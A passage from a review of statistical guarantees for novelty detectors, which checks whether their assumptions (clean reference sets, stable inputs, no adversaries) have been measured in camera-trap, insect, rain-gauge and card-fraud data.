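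A second taxonomist can check a reference set by re-identifying a random sample of it. Finding no errors in about 3,000 specimens shows with 95% confidence that contamination is below one in 1,000. The check will miss any mistake that both taxonomists make.

A statistical test can replace some of this work. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) tests whether a data source's contamination exceeds a chosen limit. On retinal photographs, with a limit of 10%, its tests kept the FDR across sources at the target level. A rejection shows that a source is too contaminated, but a source that passes may still contain aliens. The 10% limit is also a hundred times the limit in the FDR example.

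In all these experiments the researchers controlled the contamination. None of the studies reports how many aliens a deployed system's reference set contained.

### Do the known classes still look the same?

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide the most detailed evidence. Jeon, Tian and colleagues followed 546 cameras for at least six months each in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). They divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days and found that backgrounds and species proportions often changed sharply from one period to the next.

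The absolute changes in species' shares between consecutive periods summed to an average of 0.77 at one camera and 0.12 at another. Half of this sum is the total variation distance between the two periods' species mixes, which limits how much the false alarm rate can change. Suppose an owner sets a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on each period's images and uses it in the next. If only the species mix changes, the average rate could rise to at most 44% at the first camera and 11% at the second. The actual rate depends on whether the detector gives high scores to the species that became more common.

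Some of the measured change is probably chance. With 200 independent images per period and two equally common species, a camera would score about 0.08 even if nothing had changed. Repeated photographs of the same animal would raise that figure. Chance could explain much of the second camera's score but not the first's. The score does not measure changes in vegetation, weather and light, which can make a known species look unusual.

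Performance varied just as much between sites. Jeon and colleagues applied BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text, without adapting it to any camera. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and lay between 50% and 80% at 162. The model's average confidence, which can be computed without labels, was only moderately correlated with its accuracy, and many cameras did not fit the pattern. Simple signals for deciding when to update a model did about as well as random guessing. Confidence scores are likely to be of little help to an owner who wants to confirm exchangeability without labels.

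Training photographs differ from field images in insect surveys too. *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring* (2024) trained a classifier on public photographs of moth species from Quebec and Vermont. Its accuracy was 86.1% on other photographs from the same source but 77.8% on a small set of images from moth traps, an error rate about 60% higher. The accuracy of a classifier that only separated moths from other insects fell much less, from 96.2% on photographs to 95.1% on trap images. The same change of camera can therefore affect one task much more than another. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) created a benchmark to test for this problem, with curated photographs for training and trap images from many regions for testing.

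Many evaluations never test the assumption. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for 31 classes of British mammals and other images, acknowledges that its strong results do not show how the model would perform at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season. It adds that the accuracy of such models has routinely dropped when they were first deployed elsewhere, because they tend to learn features of the cameras as much as features of the animals.

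A change of setting can also make a detector look better than it is. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of wildlife images from Japanese farmland and forest, found that species differed clearly between camera positions within one region. It tests detectors on rare new species twice, once with all images and once with only night-time infrared images. Without the second test, a detector could score well by recognising unfamiliar lighting instead of new species.

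PAC guarantees also require independent inputs, and images from one camera are not independent. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested wildlife models on three public data sets not used to train them. To account for the dependence between images, it computed confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters, either all the images from a camera site or all those in one sequence. The owner of a detector could do the same when estimating a false alarm rate. The study also searched for test images that closely matched training images, and none of the 7,042 candidates was a duplicate.

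The most direct check on exchangeability is inexpensive. A taxonomist identifies 300 independent specimens of known species from the new site, and the detector's owner counts how many raise an alarm. If the guaranteed false alarm rate is 5%, about 15 should. A count of 23 or more would occur only about 3% of the time if the rate were still 5%, but more than 90% of the time if it had doubled. The camera-trap and insect studies report accuracy rather than false alarms, so they show that nominal inputs change but not how that affects a guaranteed false alarm rate. A martingale on the unlabelled stream can also signal a change, but it may react to aliens as well as to drift.

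### Do the aliens stay the same?

Every recall guarantee requires future aliens to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jeon and colleagues assume that the list of species at each camera is known in advance and evaluate rare species separately, so their data do not show how a population of aliens changes. Unknown species are probably no more stable than the known species around them, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

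An owner can check whether recall has fallen by labelling more aliens later. If the threshold has 95% recall, the chance that it misses seven or more of 59 new aliens is less than 3%. If recall has fallen to 85%, the chance is about 80%. As with the original labels, the taxonomist must find these aliens by identifying randomly chosen specimens.

Novel inputs can depend on one another in deployment. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studied blocked rain gauges in the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, a network of automated weather stations across sub-Saharan Africa. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a single report doesn't reveal the fault. Detectors have to compare each gauge with its neighbours. Four methods that do this worked well when faults occurred independently but struggled with large clusters of faulty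 gauges, which a dust storm could cause.

The method then in use on the network also tended to raise too many false alarms. It could not handle missing readings and needed at least a year of data from a station and each of its neighbours, while the network kept adding new stations. These false alarms did not violate a guarantee, because the method offered none, but a conformal method would also be short of reference data at a new station. Tematelewo simulated the blockages in the comparison, so the results do not show what share of gauges are faulty in the field.

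### How common are aliens?

The closest figure here to an alien fraction measured in the field is a rate of card fraud. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, describe a public data set of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. Many benchmark experiments, including one on these data, use test batches with 10% aliens, which is 58 times that rate.

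At the field rate and with the same settings as before, the theorem of Liu and colleagues would require about 1.2 billion payments in each sample to guarantee 90% recall with 95% confidence. Collecting the mixture sample would take about 22 years at the rate of payments in these data. For a target FDR of 10%, the limit on contamination would be 0.017%, so about 49 unnoticed frauds among the payments recorded as genuine could keep even a perfect detector from flagging anything, if they scored like the known frauds. Unnoticed frauds may well look more ordinary than the known ones, and they would then have less effect.

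Two days of data do not establish an upper bound on α for the following year, and the clean and mixture samples cannot provide one without further assumptions. The practical way to check a bound is to label a random sample at regular intervals. None of the studies discussed here sets a bound on α for a deployed system and later tests whether it held.

### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose a detector catches 95% of past frauds, and a fraudster finds a kind of payment that falls in the 5% it misses. If all new frauds are of that kind, recall drops to zero. A larger sample of past frauds would not help, because the fraudster chooses the kind of payment after the owner has set the detector's threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore call for a different kind of safety guarantee in adversarial settings.

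*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) makes a similar argument about prediction sets for network traffic. With a threshold calibrated on unaltered traffic, the sets contain the true label less often than promised if attackers modify their traffic so that the classifier gives that label a lower probability. In the extreme case, the sets never contain it.

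Guarantees on false alarms still hold if the adversary controls only the aliens and chooses them without seeing the nominal inputs in the batch. In that case, nominal payments remain exchangeable with the calibration set, so the bank's bound on the average share of false alarms holds.

An adversary who can also alter ordinary inputs can break the FDR guarantee. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who knows all the p-values and wants to waste investigators' time. The attacker makes a few ordinary inputs look highly unusual, which turns them into false alarms. The extra small p-values also raise the cut-off, so other inputs are flagged more easily. If the attacker alters c inputs and there are enough ordinary inputs to alter, the FDR rises by the average value of c/R, where R is the number of alarms after the attack.

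They tested this on the card data in batches of 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds, with a target FDR of 10%. Each row is an average over 100 simulations.

| Payments altered | Alarms before | Alarms after | False share before | False share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 49 | 57 | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 56 | 73 | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 58 | 89 | 9% | 31% |

A weak detector is easier to attack. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 10% of them alien, altering one input raised the FDR to 14% when the aliens' average score was two standard deviations above the nominal average, and to 75% when it was one standard deviation above. When aliens and nominal inputs had the same scores, the FDR reached 99%. The procedure usually raises no alarms in that case, so a single planted false alarm means that 100% of alarms are false. The attack does little practical harm, however, because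 it added only 1.1 alarms on average.

An adversary might also slip aliens into the reference set. This contamination makes FDR procedures more conservative, so the owner would see fewer alarms. No test on past data can rule out an adversary, since one may appear later. The owner has to judge who would gain from evading the detector and whether they can learn how it responds.

### Which assumptions has anyone measured?

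No assumption in the table is rated "measured and met". On benchmarks such as Shuttle, error rates come close to the guaranteed levels, but random splitting makes the inputs exchangeable by design. The nearest field example is the moth detector whose accuracy barely changed on trap images, but it had no statistical guarantee to test.

| Assumption | Verdict from field data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
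| The reference set is clean | Never measured | Researchers added the contamination themselves |
| Nominal inputs match the reference set | Measured and violated at many sites | Species mixes changed between months, and accuracy fell on trap images |
| The alien distribution is stable | Never measured | Camera-trap data track known species only |
| The bound on α is correct | Never measured | One two-day fraud rate, with no later check |
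| Nobody chooses inputs to defeat the detector | Never measured | Researchers simulated the attacks |

None of the studies discussed here reports an alien fraction, or compares a guaranteed error rate with the achieved one, for medical images from different hospitals, plankton surveys, live network traffic or requests to language-model services. In the experiment with malicious prompts, for example, the researchers fixed the malicious share of each batch at 20%.
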